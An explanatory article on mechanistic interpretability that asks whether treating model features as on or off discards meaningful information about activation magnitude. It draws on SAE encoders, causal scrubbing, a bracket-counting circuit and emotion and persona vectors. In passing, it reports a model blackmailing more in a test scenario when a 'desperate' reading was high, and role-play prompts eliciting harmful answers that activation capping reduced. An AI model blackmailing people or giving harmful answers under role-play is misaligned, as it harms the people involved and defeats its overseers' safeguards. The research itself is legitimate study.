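# Does treating a model's internal features as on or off misrepresent what it computes?

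## What it means to read a feature as on or off

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by examining its internal workings. Much of the work on large language models involves finding features, which are properties of the text or of the model's own processing that the model represents internally. One feature might track whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another whether it is in Arabic. Researchers often talk about features as if they were switches, saying that the bridge feature "is on" for one word and "is off" for the next. However, they measure a number for each feature at each word, and that number can be barely above zero or very high. Reading the feature as on or off records only whether the number exceeds some threshold.

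### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as the sum of the initial token vector and all contributions so far from the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward or MLP blocks, which transform each token's vector separately.

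A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, passes the sum through a nonlinear function and outputs one number. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing. Others appear polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers looked for features elsewhere. In the residual stream, they look for directions. They have no reason to expect the individual entries to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model.

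The assumption behind the search is the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the formulation that made it popular, in which each feature i has its own direction W_i, and the model represents active features with values x_1, x_2 and so on as the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later complained in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Olah thought linear behaviour mattered more. Part of it is what he called "intensity as scaling", which means that lengthening a feature's vector without changing its direction represents the same feature more intensely. On this view, the model represents how much of a feature is present by the vector's length.

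We can expect features to take graded values because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more as the match improves. A neuron in the next layer can pick out the feature's direction in a single step, and will be excited or inhibited in proportion to the feature's value.

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith separates a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features are linear directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. He accepts only the weak version as well supported. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the claim is well defined only when the model, the place in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset are all specified. Even where a feature has a direction, length along it need not measure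 intensity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes "value-coding" features, whose position along a line encodes something like the cosine of an angle. Doubling such a value gives a different cosine, possibly an impossible one, rather than a stronger version of the same feature. Reading this kind of feature as on or off discards the value it encodes.

Models seem to pack more features into a space than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so one strongly active feature makes others look slightly active. A small reading may therefore come from a weakly active feature or from interference by another feature, which is why researchers want a threshold for counting a feature as on.

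### How a sparse autoencoder decides what is on

The usual tool for finding feature directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it with two equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, with n entries. The encoder turns it into f, which has M entries, where M is much larger than n. Each entry f_i is the activation of one latent, a candidate feature, and is either zero or positive. The decoder turns f back into x̂, an approximation of x. Column i of W_dec, written d_i, is the direction that belongs to latent i, so the second equation amounts to

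x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M

which is the linear representation hypothesis again, with learned directions. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of the f_i at zero.

The activation function, σ, determines whether a latent counts as "on". Its input for a given latent is the pre-activation, z.

The original choice was ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a latent is on whenever z is above zero, however slightly. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θ_i above zero, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

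These rules can classify the same number differently. Suppose z is 0.3. The latent is on under ReLU but off under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5. Under TopK with k = 50, it is on if fewer than fifty other latents exceed 0.3 on that token, so the same value can count as on in one sentence and off in another. A variant, Batch TopK, shares the budget across a batch of tokens during training and then, as Barez and colleagues describe, switches to a single fixed threshold in use. Whether a latent is on therefore depends partly on the language model and partly on the convention built into the chosen encoder.

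Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate the JumpReLU threshold with a toy case in which a latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not reliably negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low values through as false positives. Lowering the encoder's bias enough to remove them also subtracts the same amount from the true positives, so the SAE underestimates their magnitudes. A separate threshold sets the low values to zero and leaves the high ones unchanged.

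The penalty that keeps f sparse causes a related problem. An L1 penalty adds an amount proportional to each latent's activation, so a latent at 6.0 adds twenty times as much as one at 0.3. Training can therefore lower the penalty by reducing every activation, an effect called shrinkage. An L0 penalty counts the latents that are on, so these two latents would add the same amount. It builds an on/off measure into the training objective, though the reconstruction term still depends on the size of the activations.

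Gated SAEs attack shrinkage by giving the two jobs to different parts of the encoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that an ordinary encoder both detects which features are active and estimates how large they are, and that the L1 penalty helps with detection while it biases the estimate. Their encoder is

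f = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The bracketed part outputs 1 for each latent that passes the gate and 0 for the others, and the ReLU part outputs a magnitude for each latent. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two outputs entry by entry, so a latent contributes its full magnitude if it passes the gate and nothing otherwise. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate's side.

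The two paths are less separate than the equation suggests, because the design saves parameters by making each row of W_mag a rescaled copy of the matching row of W_gate. If a latent's rescaling factor is s, it passes the gate exactly when its magnitude pre-activation exceeds b_mag − s·b_gate, which makes the gated encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder with that threshold. Presence and magnitude have separate adjustable settings, but the encoder computes both from the same projection of x.

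None of these encoders hands the decoder a bare yes or no. For every latent that is on, the number goes through, and the reduction to on or off happens afterwards, when a person writes the description. (Autoencoders with binary latents, which force the reduction into the network itself, are the exception.)

### One latent at two strengths

Suppose a latent that researchers have labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" has an activation of 0.3 on one token and 6.0 on another. If the threshold is zero, an on/off reading records the latent as simply "on" for both tokens.

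At an activation of 0.3, the latent adds (0.18, 0.24) to the reconstruction. At 6.0 it adds (3.6, 4.8), a vector twenty times as long. SAE training minimises squared error, and deleting the latent from an otherwise perfect reconstruction raises that error by 0.09 at the lower activation and by 36 at the higher one, a ratio of 400.

A neuron that reads the vector with input weights w gets f × (w · d) from this latent, so that input also changes twentyfold. But if the neuron's other inputs hold it far below the point where it fires, neither value makes it fire. Layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector before a component reads it, can also dampen a large contribution. A twentyfold difference in the reconstruction might therefore have a large effect on the model's output, a small one, or none, and determining which requires an experiment on the model.

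### Three claims that an on/off reading can make

Someone who reports that "the bridge feature is on" may be committed to quite different things.

The descriptive claim is that the label correctly describes when the feature fires. Checking this requires only inputs and activations. Anthropic's updates define two measures: specificity, the likelihood that the concept is present given that the feature fires, and sensitivity, the likelihood that the feature fires given that the concept is present. Both can be computed from a table of ones and zeros. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe it as a shortcoming that their own precision and recall metrics "care only about binarized values". Whether the label is correct also depends on the threshold, since a label can be right for every activation above 3 and wrong for most of those below it.

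A description of when a feature fires doesn't explain what the model does with it. Smith illustrates this with a counter in a program's loop, which is essential but matches no property of the program's input or output. The example also applies to magnitude, because the counter is "present" for as long as the loop runs, and its value determines when the loop ends.

The explanatory claim is that once a feature is on, its magnitude makes no difference to the model's output, so values of 0.3 and 6.0 are interchangeable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) studies when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. One simplification it permits is a "value merge", which treats several values of a variable as one. An on/off reading merges every value above the threshold into "on" and everything else into "off". This is faithful only if the model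 behaves the same way for all the values that are merged together.

The more modest, practical claim is that treating a feature as on or off is good enough for a given task. This claim is meaningful only once someone specifies the task and how much error is tolerable. A search tool that retrieves every document on which a latent fires may need to know only whether it fires. In steering, a researcher changes what the model does by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, and so has to choose the multiple.

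### The interchange test

The explanatory claim is about what would happen if the magnitude were different, so observing activations can't establish it. Testing it requires changing the magnitude and observing the effect. The strict way to do this comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022).

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations. If two inputs are equivalent at some point in the network under the explanation, replacing the activation there with its value on the other input should not change the model's behaviour. Redwood's example is an on/off claim that a component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Both 5 and 8 pass, so the component's activation on 8 should work equally well in a run on 5. The full algorithm works backwards from the model's output, replacing activations at each step with randomly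 chosen ones that are equivalent under the explanation. It replaces activations that are irrelevant under the explanation with values from arbitrary inputs. It then compares the model's average performance with its original performance.

For the bridge latent the simplest version runs as follows. Pick a token on which the activation is 6.0. Draw another at random from all the tokens on which the latent is on, and say its activation there is 0.3. Add (0.3 − 6.0)d, that is −5.7d, to the model's activation vector on the original token, and let the model finish its computation. Repeat over many pairs, in both directions. If magnitude makes no difference, then on average

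loss with f_i(x) replaced by f_i(x′) = loss with f_i(x) left alone

where x′ is any input on which latent i has the same on/off status as on x.

Setting the latent to zero turns it off, which tests whether its presence matters. Setting it to its average everywhere removes the difference between on and off along with the differences in strength. Neither of these ordinary ablations isolates variation among the "on" values, which is the point in dispute. Redwood adds that both can push the model into states it never normally reaches, whereas the interchange test inserts values that the latent actually takes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with average-value ablation and treats causal scrubbing as a harder standard, which its circuits do not fully meet.

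The test is stricter for the on/off reading than for the graded one. The on/off reading treats all active values as interchangeable, so the test can swap values that are very different. If the exact magnitude matters, only inputs with exactly equal magnitudes are interchangeable, and hardly any such pairs exist, so there is almost nothing to swap. Redwood Research lists the method's failure to allow swaps between merely close values of a continuous feature as one of its limitations. A fair comparison would have to allow the graded explanation to swap 5.8 for 6.0, then measure how much further apart the values can be before the model's behaviour changes.

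Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. The swaps use only the available data, so if the latent always fires near 6.0 in a dataset, an explanation can pass without the test ever trying 0.3. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together. *PLOT* (2026) makes a similar reservation about interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. A high score supports the explanation only on the pairs evaluated. Researchers also accept explanations when the swaps slightly reduce performance, which Redwood admits is inconsistent with such a strict rule. The size of the loss then indicates how much performance depended on the magnitude.

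Some of the three claims can be true of a latent while others are false. The bridge latent might fire only on text about the bridge and affect the output much more at 6.0 than at 0.3, yet knowing whether it is on could be enough for a document search. Another latent's label might be wrong for most of its weak activations, even though weak and strong activations have the same effect on the model's output.

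## What the size of an activation can encode

Researchers often don't know what the size of an activation represents, which makes it harder to say whether replacing an activation of 6.0 with one of 0.3 should change a model's output. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes using SAE latents to estimate how often a concept appears in a population of documents, and by default it records only whether each concept is present. The reason, given in a footnote, is that the size of an activation is "not a well-understood or highly interpretable quantitative property", although people think it corresponds to some kind of intensity.

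"Intensity" could mean several things. Suppose a feature's activation rises from 3 to 6 between one token and another. The increase might reflect:

- The degree of a property. A character in a story is angrier.
- Confidence that the property is present. The character is no angrier, but the text gives better evidence of anger.
- A count. The text has opened two brackets instead of one.
- A place in a sequence. The token comes later in the text.
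- A weight for later layers. Some component further on should give this token more influence than its neighbours.

The same activation can encode a position and also serve as a weight, because whether it is a weight depends on how later layers use it.

How much information is lost by treating a feature as on or off depends on what the size of its activation encodes. If the size encodes confidence that a property is present, applying a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, and the loss is mostly in the doubtful cases. If it encodes a count, a threshold shows only whether the count is above a certain number, such as one.

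### Telling degree from confidence

Degree and confidence are hard to separate in ordinary text, because a furious character usually leaves more evidence of anger than a mildly annoyed one. Even if a neuron fires more as its input better matches a template, a better match could mean more intense anger or clearer evidence of it.

An activation might encode how angry someone is, how likely it is that she is angry, or the product of the two, which is the amount of anger to expect on average. To distinguish these, an experiment would need descriptions of anger that is mild but likely, or strong but unlikely, such as "she was certainly a little angry" and "she was possibly furious". Suppose "a little angry" is 2 on a ten-point scale and "furious" is 9, and "certainly" means a probability of 0.9 and "possibly" 0.3. The products are then 1.8 for the first description and 2.7 for the second.

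| Description | Degree | Confidence | Degree × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly a little angry | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Possibly furious | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Certainly furious | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Possibly a little angry | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the activation encodes degree, "possibly furious" should score much higher than "certainly a little angry". If it encodes confidence, the order should reverse. If it encodes the product of degree and confidence, the two should score about the same, so the experiment also needs "certainly furious" and "possibly a little angry". Going from "a little angry" to "furious" raises the product by 6.3 when the anger is certain but by only 2.1 when it is possible, whereas a pure measure of degree would rise equally in both cases.

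The word "furious" might also raise the activation whatever the sentence means. Describing situations without naming the emotion and measuring the activation at a later token would reduce that problem.

Even a clean result would only be a correlation. Swapping activations between descriptions, as in the interchange test, would show how the model uses an activation's size. If the size encodes degree, a swap should change the model's answer about how angry the character is, but not its answer about how likely she is to be angry. Rating the intensity of the output is a partial substitute for this test. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated a model's text as more intensely emotional under stronger steering for five of six emotions, all except surprise. This favours the view that size encodes degree, but an intensity rating can't show whether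 the emotion also became more certain.

The same ambiguity appears in models' outputs. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) found only five distinct typical values when a model converted ten words for intensity into numbers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all became 0.50. One explanation in the paper is that the model picks 0.50 as a hedge when the size of the requested change is unclear. In that case, 0.50 reflects uncertainty about the degree, and the model may still distinguish the meanings of "slightly" and "somewhat".

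*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that how often a model is right and how confident it says it is are probably encoded in separate subspaces. The paper used linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B to predict each quantity from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probes accounted for 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

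Some of these quantities may be closer to on/off than graded. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared a probe for whether an answer is correct with a probe for whether the model will go on to withhold it. The two directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). Projections on the second direction formed two clusters, and the smaller held 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% of questions on which the model abstained. The clusters were present before the model received the prompt offering it the chance to abstain. Treating this feature as on or off seems reasonable, although some clustering is expected because the probe was trained to separate two outcomes. The two clusters also don't show that differences within a cluster have no effect.

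### A circuit that counts brackets

Counts are easier to study because there is no dispute about the right answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* follows a count through a small transformer from input to output. Researchers at OpenAI trained the model on Python code while forcing most of its weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections and these can be traced by hand. They then looked for circuits, the small sets of components that carry out particular tasks. In the task that involves the count, the model has to close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it contains another list.

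The circuit first detects opening brackets. The initial vector of an opening bracket writes to three channels (individual entries) of the residual stream, and an attention head in layer 2 combines them into a single value that is high on opening brackets.

The same head then averages the detector over the whole context. An attention head gives each token it can see a weight, based on how well the token's "key" matches the current token's "query", and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. In this head the query is close to zero and the keys are constant, so every token gets the same weight. The head writes the average to channel 1249, which the researchers call the "list depth". The channel's magnitude distinguishes a nested list from a flat one.

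A second head, in layer 4, turns the magnitude into a decision. It uses channel 1249 as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs the head's attention when no token scores high enough. The scores fall far below the sink in a flat list, so the head writes almost nothing. When the list is nested, they far exceed the sink, and the head writes a positive value that leads the model to output two brackets.

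An invented example shows how this works and how it fails. The detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 on every other token, so the average is the fraction of tokens that are opening brackets. The second head's threshold is 0.15.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested, correct |
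| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | flat, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | nested, wrong |

With this threshold, the circuit recognises a list with two opening brackets only if the list is no longer than 13 tokens. In longer lists, the average drops below 0.15, although the nesting is just as deep.

OpenAI's researchers predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them. A code comment containing an unmatched bracket made the model close a flat list twice. When a nested list was very long, both the complete model and the extracted circuit closed it only once. This error varied with the size of the activation in channel 1249. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which were trained without the restriction on weights. That suggests the dense models average over the context too, though the researchers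 traced the mechanism only in the sparse model.

Despite its name, channel 1249 holds something more like the density of brackets than the depth of the list. No fixed threshold can separate nested lists from flat ones, because an activation of 0.10 means "flat" at 10 tokens and "nested" at 20. The rule "on means nested" is therefore false outside a limited range of lengths. An on/off reading is better at predicting the model's output. If it uses the same threshold as the second head, it predicts the output correctly even where that output is wrong. But someone who knew only that the channel had switched off could not have predicted that adding more numbers to the list would cause this, because that prediction came from knowing what the magnitude was an average of.

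The second head's threshold is also a steep slope rather than a perfect step. Suppose its score is 100 times the average, the sink's score is 15, and there is only one token to attend to. The share of attention that goes to that token instead of the sink is then 1/(1 + e^(15 − score)). An average of 0.20 gives 99% and 0.10 gives under 1%, so the exact value hardly matters that far from the threshold. But 0.16 gives 73% and 0.14 gives 27%, so near the threshold, two values that both count as "on" can have noticeably different effects.

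The real circuit is somewhat more complicated than this account. Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, apparently amplifying what layer 2 has written. The researchers removed that contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate. To check this simplification, they replaced layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's plus a constant. This raised the model's loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of what layer 3 adds seems redundant. The circuit's six channels also have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The evidence for the "list depth" label comes only from this task.

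### Three values, and values that keep growing

Some nodes in these models have more than two meaningful levels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes one in the bracket circuit that takes separate values outside a list, inside a singly nested list and inside a doubly nested one. A channel in another circuit, which closes strings with the right kind of quotation mark, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. Two fixed values can't preserve three such states, although they might be enough for a task that needs only one of the distinctions. (The researchers did try forcing every node in their circuits to two values, with mixed results.)

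The paper also describes nodes with no obvious levels. Some attention key channels grow steadily through the context, which makes attention heads favour recent tokens. If the query is 1 and three successive tokens have keys of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the softmax that converts scores into weights gives them about 19%, 31% and 51% of the attention. The key's size encodes the token's position and directly affects how much attention the token gets. Replacing the keys with "low" and "high" would give every recent token the same weight. These channels may develop because most of the models in the paper lack positional embeddings, the usual way of marking each token's position. However, larger models with positional information also have latents that track position.

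These nodes can all be understood. The researchers note that some features that are hard to reduce to two values still seem understandable. For example, we can explain a key channel well as long as we mention that its value rises with position.

### Emotion readings and the severity of a situation

In large models researchers usually can't trace a magnitude from its source to its effect. They measure it and see what it varies with.

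Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that represent emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave a vector for that emotion. They then measured the emotion in a later activation by how far the activation extends along that vector (its projection).

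To test whether the readings followed a prompt's meaning, the researchers wrote messages whose seriousness depended on a number. In one, the user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the amount ranges from safe to dangerous. The readings just before the model's reply changed with the dose, although the wording stayed almost the same. In a related message, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. At the number itself, early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was pronounced just before the reply. The reading therefore appears to reflect the danger, which depends on both the number and the drug, rather than just the size of the number.

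The size of the activation could still encode confidence that there is a danger, rather than how severe the danger is. An 8,000-milligram dose makes the likely harm worse and the presence of danger more certain, so a measure of either would increase. Separating the two would require comparing cases such as a small chance of a fatal overdose and a certain stomach ache.

The model may represent how strong an emotion is through the direction of the activation as well as its length. Sofroniew and colleagues found that one of the main axes along which emotion vectors differ corresponded to arousal, with "outraged" and "enthusiastic" towards one end and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" towards the other. Positions on this axis correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings of how arousing the emotions are. A more alarming message might therefore lengthen the activation along one emotion's vector, turn it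 from a mild emotion towards a more extreme one, or both. If the activation turns, measuring it along a single emotion's vector would miss part of the change.

The Tylenol experiment shows that the dose affects the reading, but it doesn't show that the reading affects the model's reply, because the researchers changed the dose and only measured the reading. Their finding that a higher "desperate" reading accompanied more blackmail across six versions of a test scenario is also correlational. Separate steering experiments showed that adding emotion vectors changes the model's behaviour, so these directions can influence it, but that doesn't establish whether the particular gap between the 1,000- and 8,000-milligram readings makes any difference. An interchange test could check this by giving the model the 8,000-milligram message with the "terrified" reading from the 1,000-milligram one and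 seeing whether the reply becomes less alarmed.

### Persona vectors and the strength of a trait

Researchers build persona vectors in much the same way. They take a model's average activations when it shows a trait and subtract its average activations when it shows the opposite. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, did this for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Each vector came from a two-way contrast, and they tested whether projections onto it would reflect how strongly a trait was called for. They had another model write system prompts (a chatbot's standing instructions) that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then projected the activations at each prompt's last token onto the trait's vector.

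For empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, the requested level accounted for between 73% and 90% of the variance in the projections. The figure was 56–57% for sycophancy and encouragement and only 34% for hallucination. These numbers are probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the layer that gave the best average fit on the same prompts. Shorter prompts also produced larger projections than longer ones with equivalent content, so a threshold on the raw projection could count a short, mild prompt as "on" and a long, emphatic one as "off".

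Karny and colleagues measured how strongly a prompt asked for a trait, before the chatbot replied. Their result shows that the activations contain graded information about the request. They didn't alter the projections to see whether the replies changed, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the gradations.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) fitted directions in Llama 3.3 70B to graded personality scores for 406 fictional characters. The directions cleanly separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait. Pushing activations along them reliably changed the model's choices between fixed statements but had limited influence on open-ended writing. A direction can therefore measure a trait well and still have limited influence on it, perhaps because the model relies on other directions that usually vary along with the fitted one.

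*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measures how assistant-like a model currently is, and also includes an intervention on the size of that measurement. The measurement is the projection of the model's activation onto a direction, found by subtracting its average activation when playing other characters from its average when acting as its usual assistant self. In one experiment, a model played one of 275 roles for a turn and was then asked a harmful question. The lower the projection during the first turn, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The projection leaves a lot unexplained. For example, "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

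They then changed the projection directly, with a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is a chosen minimum. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a projection of 2 rises to 5, while a projection of 7 stays at 7. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections they recorded, which was close to the assistant's typical value, and applied this minimum at several layers at once. In the settings they selected, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour through role-play, without lowering performance on tests of general ability.

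This is causal evidence that the size of the projection matters. It is weaker evidence against an on/off reading, because capping raises every value below τ to τ and leaves higher values alone. If the model only distinguished "assistant" from "not assistant", with the boundary near τ, capping would be expected to produce the same improvement. To rule that out, an experiment would have to vary the projection on one side of τ and test whether the rate of harmful answers changes with it.

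## Whether weak activations mean the same as strong ones

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text on which it fires most strongly. They then apply that label to every token on which the feature is on, even where it barely fires. If weak activations occur in different contexts from strong ones, the label is wrong for many of those tokens, and an on/off record won't show which ones.

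### Labels written from the strongest examples

A latent may fire on many thousands of passages, too many for anyone to read. It makes sense to start with the passages where it fires most strongly, because there it contributes most to the reconstruction and its activation is less likely to be interference from other features. These passages also tend to look alike, which makes them easy to summarise. Researchers still use this approach. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons for detecting harmful text partly by their top-activating passages.

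*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence that a unit's most activating sentences can suggest different concepts in different datasets. The researchers started from the hypothesis that a unit's activation level encodes whether a concept is present, and read the top sentences for units in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from a set of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

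Which activations count as strongest also depends on the texts searched. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten from one dataset were weaker than all ten from the other.

Later work therefore sampled more widely. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) generated labels using examples from different parts of a latent's activation range. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used a language model to rate how well examples at different activation strengths matched a feature's label, and found the closest match at high activations.

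Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how the choice of examples affects the description of a latent. They showed a language model 40 passages on which a latent fired and asked it for a description. They then tested the description on 100 passages where the latent fired, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 where it didn't. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out passages where the latent was off, but more often missed passages where it was weakly on. Accuracy fell towards the lower deciles for every kind of description, and fell fastest for those written from the strongest examples. However, sampling evenly across the deciles could produce descriptions too broad to be informative.

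### Scores that ask only whether a feature fires

There are too many latents for people to check every label, so a second language model usually scores the labels. Given a label and some text, it predicts what the latent does on that text.

| Score | What the scoring model has to predict | Does strength count? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | No |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones on which it fires | No |
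| Simulation | How strongly it fires on each token | Yes |

Simulation, the oldest of the three methods, usually scores a label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Detection and fuzzing, which Paulo and colleagues introduced as alternatives that need less compute, treat a feature as either on or off. A label can therefore get a perfect score on both without explaining any of the difference between an activation of 0.3 and one of 6.0.

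Paulo and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that a label should work as a binary classifier, because latents are off almost all the time, so a prediction of "off" or "on at the average strength" could capture most of the variance. We can check this with some algebra. Suppose a latent fires on a share p of tokens, and its activations when it is on have mean m and standard deviation s. Someone who knows exactly when it fires, and guesses m each time, accounts for this share of the variance:

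(1 − p)m² / ((1 − p)m² + s²)

For a rare latent, p is close to zero, so the share is about m²/(m² + s²). Rarity alone doesn't make the share large, because it depends on how much the active values vary relative to their mean. The share is 80% if s is half of m, and 20% if s is twice m. If the bridge latent's active tokens are split evenly between 0.3 and 6.0, then m is 3.15, s is 2.85, and the share is 55%.

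A simulation score can be high even when the guesses never distinguish weak activations from strong ones. In the same example, a perfect on/off guess for the bridge latent would have a correlation of about 0.74 with its true activations over ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues found that, of their new scores, fuzzing correlated most with simulation. They explain that because activations are so sparse, simulation is mostly a matter of picking the right tokens.

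These scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents while varying the texts, the random choice of examples, the model writing the labels and the labels' wording. For simulation on a small model, Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed. A good detection score and a bad simulation score from a single run are therefore weak evidence that a latent's label misses something about strength. Their detection test also compared top-activating passages with random ones, so it didn't cover weak activations.

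### A feature that changes with its strength

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that fires in different contexts when its activation is weak than when it is strong. The latent comes from a transcoder trained on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. In the top seven deciles of its activation range, it seems to fire on several kinds of token inside docstrings, the plain-text passages that explain what a piece of Python code does. In the lower deciles, it fires in a wider range of contexts unrelated to code.

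The automatically generated label describes "special characters and symbols" that denote comments, separate parameters and so on, but doesn't mention docstrings. The labelling model was given examples from every decile, so the label could be too broad in the way Paulo and colleagues warned about. A label written only from the strongest examples would probably have described docstrings more accurately but been wrong about all the weaker activations.

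If a label is wrong for the bottom three deciles, and these are deciles of the latent's firings, an on/off record would be misleading 30% of the time that it records "on". But the weak firings account for far less than 30% of what the latent adds to the reconstruction. If its activations follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, the bottom 30% of firings make up about 5% of the total activation and 0.6% of the total squared activation, which is what matters for squared error. An on/off reading therefore gives weak firings much more weight than they have in the reconstruction.

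Quirke and colleagues worried that SAEs might "hide" uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each active latent, so they trained coders whose latents could only be zero or one. The docstring latent is one case study, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also can't show whether the weak activations affect the language model's output.

### Removing the weakest neuron activations

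The largest recent study of that question concerns neurons rather than SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In this model, a shared expert also processes every token.

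Goodfire removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, the chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons for a given token. Goodfire kept the strongest 320, set the others to zero and left the shared expert unchanged.

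Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their influence on later computation at the extremes of their range, above the 97th percentile for positive activations and below the 3rd percentile for negative ones. Most neurons had a single computational role, or one role that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

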